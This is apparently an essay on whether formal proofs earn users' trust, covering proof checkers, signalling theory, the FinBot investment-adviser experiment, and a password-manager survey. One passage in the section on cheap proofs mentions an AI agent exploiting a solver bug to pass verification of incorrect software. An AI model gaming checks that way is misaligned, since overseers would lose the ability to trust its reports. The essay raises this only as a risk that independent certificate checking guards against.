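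In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already argued against program verification based on how mathematicians work. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through a similar process. Anthropic notes that it ran to 129 pages and took months of careful work to verify. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs would never get this attention because they are too long and boring. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into a verification system and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". This raises the question of why anyone should believe the message.

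The usual reply is that a proof checker can verify a proof so that people don't have to read it. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, relied on computer calculations that people found hard to check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that Georges Gonthier later wrote a version of about 60,000 lines for the proof checker Rocq. A sceptic now needs only to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checker. The same checker is used for every proof, so scrutiny of it accumulates over the years, much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought necessary.

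*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) goes further by using AI agents to build verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce, so nobody has to believe a solver's verdict without a check. People must still trust the proof checkers' small cores, the compilers, a few parsers (programs that read in the files) and the specifications.

With a proof checker, the customer no longer has to trust that the engineers reasoned well through thousands of steps, but she still has to take other people's word that somebody ran the checker on the right files and that the bank's plain-language summary matches the formal statement. Even professionals can get that match wrong. Nagashima cites research that found discrepancies between AI-generated mathematical arguments in ordinary language and their formal versions. But anyone with the files and some training can repeat the check in an afternoon, which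 makes lying riskier for the bank.

### What makes a claim hard to fake

Economists have studied how buyers should respond to claims they cannot check. In George Akerlof's "market for lemons", sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Owners of good cars therefore look for a signal, something that owners of bad cars cannot do or would find too expensive. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, a degree can reveal ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get one.

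A formal proof can serve as a signal to a bank's customer only if something ties it to the claim she reads. Producing a proof takes expensive expertise, and a bank whose adviser breaks the 45 per cent limit cannot prove that the adviser keeps to it, however much the bank spends, because no correct proof of a false statement exists. But the customer sees only a sentence on a web page, and a dishonest bank can print that sentence for nothing.

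She can use Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, to work out how much a bank's claim to have a proof should raise her confidence. Suppose 1,000 banks have automated advisers and 700 of the advisers keep to the limit, so she starts with a probability of 0.7. Suppose 90 per cent of these 700 good banks claim to have a proof, and 60 per cent of the 300 bad ones do too. That makes 630 claims from good banks and 180 from bad ones, so the probability that a bank making the claim is good is 630/810, or about 0.78, only slightly higher than before.

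Now suppose a regulator checks the claims and punishes false ones, and only 2 per cent of the bad banks still take the risk. Bad banks then make only 6 claims, and the probability rises to 630/636, or 0.99.

| | Good banks that claim a proof | Bad banks that claim a proof | Probability that a bank is good if it claims a proof | Probability that it is good if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 630 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
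| Checks | 630 of 700 | 6 of 300 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The claim's wording and the difficulty of the mathematics are the same in both rows. The customer needs to know how often bad banks get away with the claim, which depends on enforcement. If she has no idea, she cannot tell whether 0.78 or 0.99 is closer to the truth. If bad banks made the claim as often as good ones, her estimate would stay at 0.7.

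Checks can deter false claims without catching all of them. If a false claim would earn a bank €1 million and the regulator would discover one in ten, a penalty of more than €10 million makes lying unprofitable on average. For VIPER, the risk that a false claim would be exposed was small at first. Several years passed between the first announcement and the critical review, and companies were selling the chip for much of that time.

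### When proofs become cheap

A bank that paid specialists for years of work on a proof at least showed that it was willing to spend heavily on its adviser. If an AI agent can write the proof overnight, careless banks can afford one too, so a proof gives the customer less reason to think that the bank is careful in general.

The proof can still separate good advisers from bad ones, because a sound checker accepts a correct proof and rejects a false one regardless of the effort spent writing it. This matters more as AI improves, since *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as for correct software. For instance, an agent rewarded for passing verification might exploit a bug in the solver. Requiring a certificate that a separate checker can test prevents that exploit from working.

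Cheap proofs could even make the signal stronger, because a bank without one looks worse if nearly every good bank can afford one. If 99 per cent of the good banks in the second row of the table claimed a proof, instead of 90 per cent, the probability that a bank that claims no proof is good would fall from 0.19 to about 0.02.

But a bad bank can also take advantage of easy proofs by proving something trivial. It could prove that its adviser never puts more than 100 per cent of a customer's money into stocks, then truthfully advertise a "mathematically verified" adviser. A regulator who checked only that a proof existed would approve the claim, and the share of bad banks making it would rise back towards 60 per cent. The regulator also has to check the specification and prevent the bank from suggesting more than it has proved.

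### How people use a signal that is true

Signalling theory assumes that buyers use information sensibly. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested whether they do so in a simulated market for AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth a small bonus. For every decision, people could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems.

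Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15 per cent. Based on earlier evidence, the researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, so a low label always meant a lemon. After each decision, people learned whether the answer was right and got a new set of ten systems.

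| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is good | Chance that one with a high label is good | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw the labels avoided lemons more often in all three markets and earned significantly more in the first two. The labels helped them choose a better system once they had decided to use one, but they did not delegate significantly more or less often than people who saw only names. Where nine in ten systems were lemons, even a system with a high label had only a 25 per cent chance of being good. Many people still delegated there, although they would have done better to answer for themselves.

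Another group of 30 faced nine lemons but had full information, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated more than people without information in the same market, and earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions. But they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, even though the system was right nine times in ten. This cost them an average of 147 of the roughly 810 coins they could have expected by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may be the reasons, but their experiment did not test this.

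The labels described accuracy, and the researchers guaranteed that they were true, so the experiment didn't test whether people would believe a bank's claim of proof. The results suggest that if customers did believe it, those who had already decided to use an automated adviser might choose a verified one over its rivals, but those who would rather manage their own money might continue to do so, even with perfect information. However, the stakes were tiny, and people could attempt each task themselves, which is harder when investing an inheritance.

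### Leaving the proof to someone else

A bank could tell customers directly that it has a proof, or it could send the proof to a regulator. The regulator's experts would then run the checker, read the specification and confirm that the bank uses the system it verified. Customers would rely on the regulator's approval and might never hear about the proof.

For most people the second arrangement makes premise 2 easier to satisfy. A customer who gets the message from the bank has to judge a specialised claim from a company that wants her money. If the message comes through a regulator, she has to judge whether a public body is competent and independent. That is a more familiar question, and journalists, courts and rival banks can help her answer it. She still has to trust the regulator, though, and people may not.

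Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that attempts to explain opaque AI systems to users have largely failed, and that experts should test and certify the systems instead. They say people can rely on a system without understanding how it works if it performs consistently and its results can be checked. Their proposal is broader than formal proof, because by verification they mean tests of a system's predictions by specialists in the relevant field. A financial regulator would probably want both a formal proof and tests of this kind.

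An intermediary helps only if it checks something. VIPER's claim of proof passed from the laboratory to licensees, and then to the press and potential buyers, without becoming any better supported. *Position* (2026), which proposes standard machine-readable records of AI risks, distinguishes a record's integrity from its truthfulness. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered a developer's report since the developer signed it, but outsiders still have to check whether the report was true. *Position* warns that without this check, the records could become "compliance theater". If nobody examined the proof, a bank's signed statement that it has verified its adviser would be no better than an unsigned one.

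*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection to cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify claims about an AI system without full access to it. Companies often refuse such access on grounds such as trade secrecy. To make a claim checkable, researchers have to turn a messy question about responsible behaviour into a computational one. The paper argues that the methods rest on shared assumptions that nobody has properly examined, and that the resulting errors leave loopholes for dishonest companies. People may then trust a company more because it has passed a check it knows how to get around.

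Paris and colleagues do not discuss proofs like the bank's, but the danger is similar. The bank could verify its adviser, pass the regulator's check, and then change its questionnaire so that fewer people score as averse to risk. The proof would still be correct and the limit would still hold for everyone it covers, but many cautious customers would have lost its protection. A proof checker would not detect this, but an inspector who compared the old and new forms might. Paris and colleagues therefore want verification to include both technical and non-technical methods. For the bank, that would mean giving the regulator access to its forms, complaints and sales practices along with the proof.

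## The investment adviser experiment

In December 2024 and early January 2025, Tausch and colleagues presented 520 people in Germany with the bank customer's decision. This was a vignette experiment, in which participants respond to a description of an imaginary situation. The researchers predicted that people would trust an AI adviser more, and invest more, if an outside body had certified it, and more still if it came with a mathematical proof. They registered these predictions publicly in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

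Neither prediction held up. The authors still saw signs that the proof affected how much money people handed over, and they ask in their subtitle whether verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". The evidence is fairly good for "irrelevant" but weak for "decisive".

### What participants read and did

Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and wanted an adviser at an online bank, FinAid, to invest part of it. The researchers assigned them largely at random to four groups. Three groups dealt with FinBot, an AI adviser that the bank had supposedly used since 2022, and the fourth with Holger Müller, a trained banker whose qualifications met the standards of the chamber of commerce.

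The FinBot groups received different information about quality assurance. One group received none. Another read that TÜV, a German inspection company best known for checking cars, had tested FinBot. They read that the testing ensured that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but did not ensure that it functioned correctly.

The remaining group read that FinBot had passed a mathematical verification. According to the description, a formal proof showed that it functioned correctly, a computer had checked its results, and it would therefore reliably deliver the results it was supposed to. The group also read that the verification did not ensure standards and appropriate processes in FinBot's work.

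This introduction doesn't specify who did the verifying or what "correct" means. The researchers meant that FinBot takes account of a client's risk preferences and investment goals. They explained this to readers of the paper in a short summary that participants never saw. Participants did see a mock-up of the bank's website with details of the assurance, so some may have learned more there.

Everyone then completed a simulated interview about their financial experience and preferences. The adviser presented a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, and participants chose how much to invest, from nothing to the full €100,000. Any money they didn't invest would go into an instant-access account, where inflation and costs would reduce its value. They also filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the adviser, how dependable it seemed and how well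 they thought they understood it.

Finally, the researchers moved the story forward five years. Half the participants learned that the adviser's investments had gained 10 per cent a year, and the other half that they had lost 3 per cent a year. At those rates, €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900. Participants then answered the questions about trust and dependability again.

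### Trust and felt understanding

The results before the news of a gain or loss were as follows.

| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mistrust (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Felt clarity of mental model (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
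| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Most common investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 |

People trusted the verified FinBot slightly less than the one with no assurance. If the descriptions had no effect on trust, differences at least this large among the three FinBot groups would still appear by chance in about half of such experiments (p = .52). The dependability ratings were almost identical (p = .94).

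A small experiment can miss a real effect, but a confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. Trust averaged lower for the verified FinBot than for the unassured one, with a d of about −0.13 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.11. Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. On the five-point scale, the interval runs from a loss of a third of a point to a gain of a tenth. The proof may have raised trust slightly or lowered it somewhat, but a substantial increase is hard to reconcile with these answers.

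The mistrust scores are oddly high, averaging nearly 4 out of 5, well above the trust scores, and they are no lower for the human adviser. The proof did not lower them either. The paper lists a vigilance scale among its questionnaires but no mistrust scale, so the mistrust scores may come from the vigilance items. That could explain the high scores, since people can reasonably stay vigilant with any adviser who handles an inheritance.

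Only the clarity of people's mental model, meaning their picture of how the adviser works, differed significantly between the groups. Participants rated statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works", and the average was 2.95 without assurance and 3.30 with the proof (d ≈ 0.5). Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large among the three groups (p < .001). The certified FinBot scored in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others.

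Tausch and colleagues conclude that quality assurance gives people a clearer mental model, and that users of the verified FinBot seem to have a good idea of how to use it. But the questionnaire measured only how well people thought they understood the system. A participant who mistook the proof for a guarantee of profit could still have felt very clear about FinBot. The group without assurance also read less about FinBot than the others, so a few extra sentences on any subject might have had some of the same effect.

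The rise in felt clarity suggests that at least some participants noticed the text about the proof, but nothing else in the experiment shows that they did. The control question was about who had put together and managed the portfolio, and participants could answer it without reading anything about verification.

### How much money people handed over

Mean investments rose in the order the authors had predicted. People gave the verified FinBot €4,346 more on average than the unassured one, but individual investments varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,400, that the differences among the three FinBot groups are well within the range of chance (p = .538). Because investments bunched at certain amounts instead of following a bell curve, the authors also compared the groups by rank, a method that does not assume a bell curve, and again found no significant difference (p =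 .417). A randomly chosen person from the verified group would have invested more than a randomly chosen person from the unassured group roughly 55 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with 50 if verification had no effect.

The 95 per cent interval for the difference in means runs from about −€3,250 to about +€11,950, so the proof could have reduced investments slightly or raised them by almost a quarter. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. If the true effect were €4,346, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2, about €6,300 here, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, three times as many as Tausch and colleagues had.

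The researchers had calculated that 489 people would be enough to detect a somewhat larger effect. That sample size fits a comparison of four groups, but their tests of quality assurance left out the human adviser's clients and so used only 392 people.

### Is "decisive" justified?

The paper's case for an effect on behaviour rests mostly on the median investment, which was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the other two. A median can jump a long way when people favour round numbers. In a group of 133, it is the 67th amount in order of size. If 66 people invest €50,000 or less and the next person invests €65,000, the median is €65,000. If that one person chose €50,000 instead, the median would drop to €50,000. The actual amounts may not have been so finely balanced, but participants did cluster at sums such as €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000. The rank test is a better guide to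 whether the verified group as a whole invested more.

More people gave everything to the verified FinBot than to the unassured one (17 against 12), but more also gave it nothing (10 against 7). These numbers are too small to show whether the proof made some people bolder and others more cautious.

People with the verified adviser reported slightly less trust but invested slightly more. In a model that holds trust constant, each step up in quality assurance went with about €3,200 more invested. Tausch and colleagues report a p-value of .271 for this association, but comparing the fit of their models with and without quality assurance implies a value nearer .07. That would still miss the usual .05 threshold, but it would make the association worth testing again.

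The paper reports that people invested significantly more with Holger Müller, the human adviser, than with the three FinBots combined. The details of the test, however, match a comparison of Müller with only the unassured FinBot, where the gap was about €8,000. The gap between Müller and the verified FinBot was less than €3,700 and not significant. These results don't show that a proof helps a machine catch up with a human, because the difference between the verified and unassured FinBots was not significant.

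The paper contains other slips. Its abstract puts the inheritance at €10,000, which cannot be right if the median investment was several times that. According to the discussion section, people invested "about 2,000 €" more on average with a verified adviser. The actual gap was €4,346 compared with the unassured FinBot and €1,565 compared with the certified one. The €2,000 figure may come from another of the paper's models, in which investment rose by about €2,024 with each step up in quality assurance (p = .300). None of these slips changes the results of the main tests.

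The subtitle ends in a question mark, and the authors say plainly that the differences in investment are only descriptive. Elsewhere, though, they write of "strong descriptive hints" and ask why quality assurance affects behaviour when it doesn't affect trust, as though they had established the effect on behaviour. "Undetermined" would be a fairer word than "decisive". The evidence rules out a large benefit to trust from this particular text, but the effect on investment could be anything from no benefit to a commercially useful one.

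### News of a gain or a loss

The participants' ratings changed much more when they learned how the investment had turned out. People who heard of a gain trusted their adviser far more than people who heard of a loss, with a d of 1.25, or roughly a full point on the five-point scale. The proof could plausibly have added at most 0.11. Dependability ratings averaged 4.50 beforehand, 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The loss therefore changed ratings more than twice as much as the gain, though the loss was 14 per cent over the five years and the gain was 61 per cent.

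The size of this effect depends on the outcomes the researchers chose. It would presumably have been much smaller if they had compared a gain of 5 per cent with one of 4. The news was also simple, and participants read it shortly before answering the questions, whereas the interview and the portfolio came between the text about the proof and the first round of questions. But a real customer would be in much the same position, since she would read about the proof once, when signing up, and see her balance every month.

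Tausch and colleagues regard this reaction as a problem. They argue that a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than one investment result, which depends on many other things, and they note that participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible for the result. But participants had also read that the investment strategy itself had succeeded or failed, so anyone who wanted good returns had some reason to think less of an adviser whose strategy failed.

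How far a loss should lower a customer's trust in an adviser depends on how often good and bad advisers lose money. Suppose half of all advisers are good, and over five years a good one loses money 20 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent. After a loss, the probability that the customer's adviser is good falls from 50 to 33 per cent. After a gain, it rises only to 57 per cent. So it can be reasonable to react more strongly to losses than to gains, but a customer still shouldn't judge an adviser on a single result.

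People can get better evidence about a system from using it than from a single investment result. Wischnewski, one of the FinBot researchers, and three colleagues had 644 people identify bacterial infestation with help from either a reliable or an unreliable AI system. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of the experiment, people initially trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19). After they used it, the system's reliability became the strongest predictor of their trust. These participants could learn from the system's mistakes, while the FinBot participants saw only an investment total, which also depended on the market.

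*Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) describes the gap between technical verification and human trust as a fundamental challenge. The fictional bank's customers illustrate one cause of that gap. Their trust fell when their investments lost value, even though the loss did not affect FinBot's proof.

The researchers also expected customers with an assured adviser to be more disappointed by a loss, since they had been led to expect more. They found no such pattern for mistrust or dependability. The drop in trust varied with the adviser (p = .038), but follow-up comparisons showed no clear difference between any two advisers. They suggest that Holger Müller, who started with the most trust, may have lost the most. The results show no sign that the proof protected FinBot's reputation when it lost money, or that it made the damage worse.

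### Why the proof made so little difference

Tausch and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people did not notice the cue or did not use it. The increase in felt clarity suggests that some did notice it, but does not explain why they gave it so little weight. Similarly, an earlier experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals for AI systems generally did not affect people's trust.

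People can also disregard a cue that is easy to understand. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as the bank's own chatbot and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. The FinBot participants had to work out the significance of a fact much more obscure than a conflict of interest, so it would not be surprising if many ignored it.

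The lack of real stakes is another possible explanation. Participants received €3.07 however they invested, so they had nothing to lose by skimming. People with little at stake tend to think less about a message, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Participants were not simply indifferent, as the paper notes, because news of gains and losses had large effects in the same imaginary setting. But working out what follows from a formal guarantee takes some effort, whereas thinking well of someone who has made you money takes almost none, even in a story. Real money might therefore make people consider the proof more closely, but it might equally make them examine it more sceptically.

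The paper also concedes that the experiment barely explained what formal verification is. A study of students suggests that even people with some training may need more than the word "verified". *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formally checks mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose substantially as they went through the proof and confirmed that the system had understood each step as they meant it. The FinBot introduction gave participants no steps to check and did not state which property the proof covered.

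Tausch and colleagues also speculate that seals might influence behaviour unconsciously, so that people invest more without reporting more trust. They propose testing this with eye-tracking and physiological measurements. An unconscious influence would explain a difference between trust and behaviour, but the experiment did not establish that behaviour changed. Even if it did change, people might have had a conscious reason, such as believing that the proof ruled out one kind of loss.

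The paper does not discuss whether participants cared about what was proved. The proof concerned whether FinBot respects a client's preferences, but the later reactions suggest that people judged advisers largely by their returns. A customer who worries mainly about the stock market has little reason to give FinBot more money because it respects her preferences. If the proof does not change her trust, that trust is well calibrated, at least on that point.

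The portfolio may even have made the proof less convincing. The researchers showed all groups the same description of a portfolio that included cryptocurrencies, and presented it as tailored to the individual. A cautious participant who had just described her attitude to risk could well have wondered what "correct functioning" meant. Participants who thought the portfolio riskier trusted their adviser less (a correlation of −0.48) and invested less (−0.30). These correlations cannot establish that the portfolio caused the distrust, but they suggest that people took more notice of it than of the description of the proof.

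The experiment also tested a proof and a warning together. Only people with a certified or verified FinBot read a warning about what the assurance did not cover. Being told that nothing ensures "standards and appropriate processes" could easily put someone off. If the proof raised trust and the warning lowered it by the same amount, the scores would look much as they do. The researchers had good reason to include the warnings, since an honest label should state its limits.

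The certified and verified versions also differed in who vouched for FinBot. The certificate came from TÜV, which most Germans know, while the claim of proof came from the bank alone. Because a careless bank could print the same claim, it should improve a sensible customer's opinion of FinBot only slightly, and an experiment of this size would probably miss such a small effect. The small response therefore doesn't show that people undervalue formal proofs, since they may have given an unsupported claim about as much weight as it deserved.

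### The follow-up

Tausch and colleagues announced a second experiment with financial incentives, a longer explanation of formal verification and an investment measure less open to erratic answers. It does not seem to have been published yet. RC Trust, the research centre that funded the FinBot experiment, has a publication list on its page *Dr. Magdalena Wischnewski* that includes papers from April 2026 but none on the second experiment. TU Dortmund's *V3ML* describes a related project at the same centre, in which people encounter automated decisions in a driving simulator rather than financial advice, but gives no results.

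To give participants real stakes, it would be fairer to tie their pay to the property FinBot's proof covers than to their investment returns. The proof does not cover returns, so if pay depended on them, even people who understood the proof perfectly would have little reason to invest more. Participants could instead set a limit on risk and lose their bonus if the adviser exceeded it. Some would have an adviser with a proof that it never exceeds the limit, and others an adviser without one. If both groups still invested the same amount, it would be much harder to argue that the proof was about the wrong thing.

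## What people say they want

The verified FinBot did not earn the most trust, although Tausch and colleagues had reason to expect it would. In earlier research, people rated formal verification as a more important seal for AI than seals about transparency or training data. They also regarded it as relevant to a system's performance, which matters to investors.

The prediction was based on the assumption that people who value a proof when asked about it will also respond to one when they make a decision. What people say they want, which economists call a stated preference, can be sincere and still have little effect on behaviour. The bank customer might tell an interviewer that any program handling her inheritance should be mathematically verified, then invest the same €50,000 whether or not the sign-up page mentions a proof. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71 per cent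 of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or professional designations very important when looking for a financial adviser. Yet FinBot's certificate did not raise trust either. Some of those investors may have been thinking of a human adviser's qualifications, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

### The seal people want most and understand least

Wischnewski and colleagues ran a pre-registered online study of whether seals increase trust in AI systems, and also examined qualitatively what people expect from such seals. The seals generally had no effect on trust. Participants wanted verification most, although verification seals were the ones they understood least.

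People often want a result without knowing how it is achieved, which may explain why participants most wanted what they understood least. A patient can want sterile instruments without knowing how a steriliser works. If participants thought verification was about whether the AI does its job, they could sensibly rank it above information about training data, which matters to most people only because it affects how the AI does its job. Another possible explanation is that participants understood "verified" in its everyday sense of "someone has checked this and it's fine". In that case they wanted a check, and a thorough test might have satisfied them as much as a proof.

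People can also want an AI system to be verified without thinking better of it once it has been. A diner, for example, may insist that inspectors visit restaurant kitchens but think no better of a restaurant when she sees a certificate by the door. She may have already assumed that the kitchen had been inspected, or she may doubt the certificate or not know what it covers.

According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues explain the lack of effect by a "trust tipping point", an idea from earlier research on labels. A label increases people's trust only below a certain level of trustworthiness, because above that level they already trust the system enough that a label adds nothing. This would explain why a seal might help an unknown website but not a well-presented AI system.

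The idea is hard to test unless researchers say in advance where the tipping point lies. The FinBot without assurance earned only moderate trust, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the tipping point could be lower still. A better test would put the same seal on a polished system and a shabby one, and check whether it raises trust only in the shabby one.

### Trust in the issuer

Wischnewski and colleagues did find that participants trusted the AI system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense if a seal is a signal. In the example of the 1,000 banks, a claim of proof was strong evidence only when a regulator checked such claims, and a person who trusts the issuer believes that someone has checked the claim.

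If a seal works for people who trust its issuer, it should raise average trust a little. Suppose 40 per cent of participants trust the issuer and the seal raises their trust by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The average then rises by 0.12 points, which a study could easily miss. The average might not rise at all if the seal lowers trust among people who distrust the issuer.

Trust in the issuer can also be linked to trust in the system even if the seal has no effect, because some people are trusting by nature and would rate both the institution and the AI as trustworthy. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare people who trust the issuer and see its seal with people who trust the issuer and see no seal. They could also randomly assign participants to see the same seal with the name of either a respected or a disreputable institution.

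*Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports a similar pattern in recruitment. In its experiment, 180 people considered employers that used either AI or humans for selection interviews. They found the employers that used AI less attractive, partly because the procedure seemed less fair. Whether certification helped depended heavily on how trustworthy they thought the label was. Here too, a generally trusting person might approve of both the label and the employer, but it is reassuring that the pattern appears in a different setting.

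A layperson can't run a proof checker herself, so a verification seal from an issuer she has never heard of may do little to earn her trust.

### Interviews about a password manager

The nearest study outside AI concerns password managers, which generate passwords and store them in an encrypted vault that the user opens with a single primary password. It grew out of a research agenda by Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*. They reported that nobody had yet studied how formal verification affects people's use of software. They wanted to know how users perceive it, what users misunderstand about it, whether it leads them to adopt a product, and for which products it matters most.

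The researchers hoped the answers would help verified software spread, so they were not neutral about the outcome. But they also warned that participants in such studies tend to agree with the researchers, and that developers should not overstate what a proof guarantees, since a verified product may still be vulnerable.

For *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) first interviewed 15 people, recruited through their own network, for about 50 minutes each. Ten tried a version of the password manager Bitwarden with a green icon and explanations that marked certain features as formally verified, and five tried the ordinary version. The icon appeared beside the vault, the primary password box, the password generator and the clipboard settings. None of these features was verified. Participants read that the product was still in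 development and that some verified features were not fully implemented.

When the interviewer asked the ten people who saw the icon what it meant, five mentioned formal verification and the other five said something about security, for instance that the passwords were safe. Six correctly named the generator and the storage as verified, one could not answer, and three (30 per cent) wrongly thought that the whole product was verified. One of these three explained that the icon had appeared in several places. With only ten people, the true share who would make this mistake could be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

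Carreira and colleagues write that users said they trusted the verified version more, but they give no figures. The study had fifteen participants, all from the researchers' own network, so even with figures it could not have settled whether verification increases trust.

### The survey

Carreira and colleagues then surveyed 200 people online, with an average age of 26. The researchers suspected that their explanations in the interviews had led people to confuse verification with security, so they avoided the term "formal verification" in the survey. Participants read an imaginary news story about password managers, then rated how far they agreed that each of seven factors, shown in random order, would make them more willing to use one.

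One factor was that the product is "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Another was certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", a body the researchers invented.

| Factor | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners to use | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
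| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the invented body | 76.5% |
| Has support materials, such as tutorials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

Mathematical correctness received 173 votes, one fewer than ease of use, which came first. An overall test showed that participants did not rate all seven factors alike, but most of the 21 possible pairs did not differ significantly.

Carreira and colleagues conclude that users seem more willing to use a formally verified password manager than an unverified one. Their survey can't show this, because no participant compared the two. They could have tested it by describing the same product to two groups, mentioning the proof to only one, and asking both how willing they were to use it. FinBot's designers did roughly this with an investment adviser and found no increase in trust.

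The questions also made it easy to agree. All seven factors are attractive, as Carreira and colleagues acknowledge, and participants could endorse every one without giving anything up. They did not have to say whether they would pay more for a proof or put up with a clumsier product to get one. Taken literally, the percentages mean that being mathematically correct matters more than being free, yet the password managers participants mentioned most often were Google Chrome's, Bitwarden and Apple's Keychain, which can all be used for free. These choices don't show that people would reject a verified product, since they may never have come across one, but they suggest that price and convenience matter more in practice than in the survey.

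The wording is a more serious problem. Participants read that the features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" and then said whether this would make them more willing to use the product. Anyone who disagreed was in effect saying that a more trustworthy password manager did not appeal to them. Few companies could honestly make a claim this broad. Carreira and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on verifying password managers and have concentrated on the password generator. An honest label would therefore have to make a narrower, less exciting claim, and the survey did not test how people would respond to that.

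### The invented certifier

The figure for the invented body is more informative. Carreira and colleagues included it to test whether people would endorse any factor that sounded good, and 153 of the 200 endorsed it. This gives a rough idea of how many people will approve of an impressive phrase that refers to nothing real. Mathematical correctness received 20 more votes, a lead of 10 percentage points.

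That lead is probably not due to chance. The same people rated both factors, and 27 of them did not endorse mathematical correctness. Even if all 27 endorsed the invented body, another 47 must have endorsed mathematics but not the body. If the two factors were equally attractive, a split as uneven as 47 to 27 would occur only about three times in a hundred, and any other overlap between the answers would make the result even less likely. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because one or two of the 21 pairs compared are likely to look different by luck. However, the statistical test named in the results section is designed for separate groups of people and can miss differences when the same people rate everything, so the study may have found fewer significant differences than it should have.

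So participants distinguished somewhat between the factors, and a claim about mathematics appealed to them more than a certificate from a body they had never heard of. But that lead can't be attributed to the proof alone, because the mathematical factor came with an explanation and a promise of trustworthiness, while the certifier had only a name. The other factor with "trustworthy" in its wording, a familiar company, was only 5 points behind mathematics, and that gap could well be due to chance.

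The people who endorsed the invented body had no reason to suspect that it was fictional, and a certificate from a real group of security experts would be a sensible reason to choose a product. A certifier they knew might have scored higher than the claim of mathematical proof. A fairer comparison would test that claim against an equally impressive-sounding but meaningless one, such as "algebraically optimised", and promise the same trustworthiness for both.

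### The reasons people gave

Carreira and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers about mathematical correctness. Sixty-seven participants, about 35 per cent, cited the use of mathematics. One wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". Another liked products with scientific proof that they work. More than half of those who valued verification mentioned security, often citing qualities relevant to any password manager, such as the strength of the passwords it generates.

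These answers suggest that many participants relied on the rule of thumb that anything mathematical must be reliable. But they may also have been echoing the question, which reminded them that they had just said they were more willing to use a "mathematically correct" password manager and asked why.

People who were neutral about formal verification often said they did not understand it. Some who saw no value in it distrusted password managers in general, including one participant who did not "believe in that kind of app". A proof is unlikely to persuade people like this, though they are the ones whose trust the makers of password managers most need to gain.

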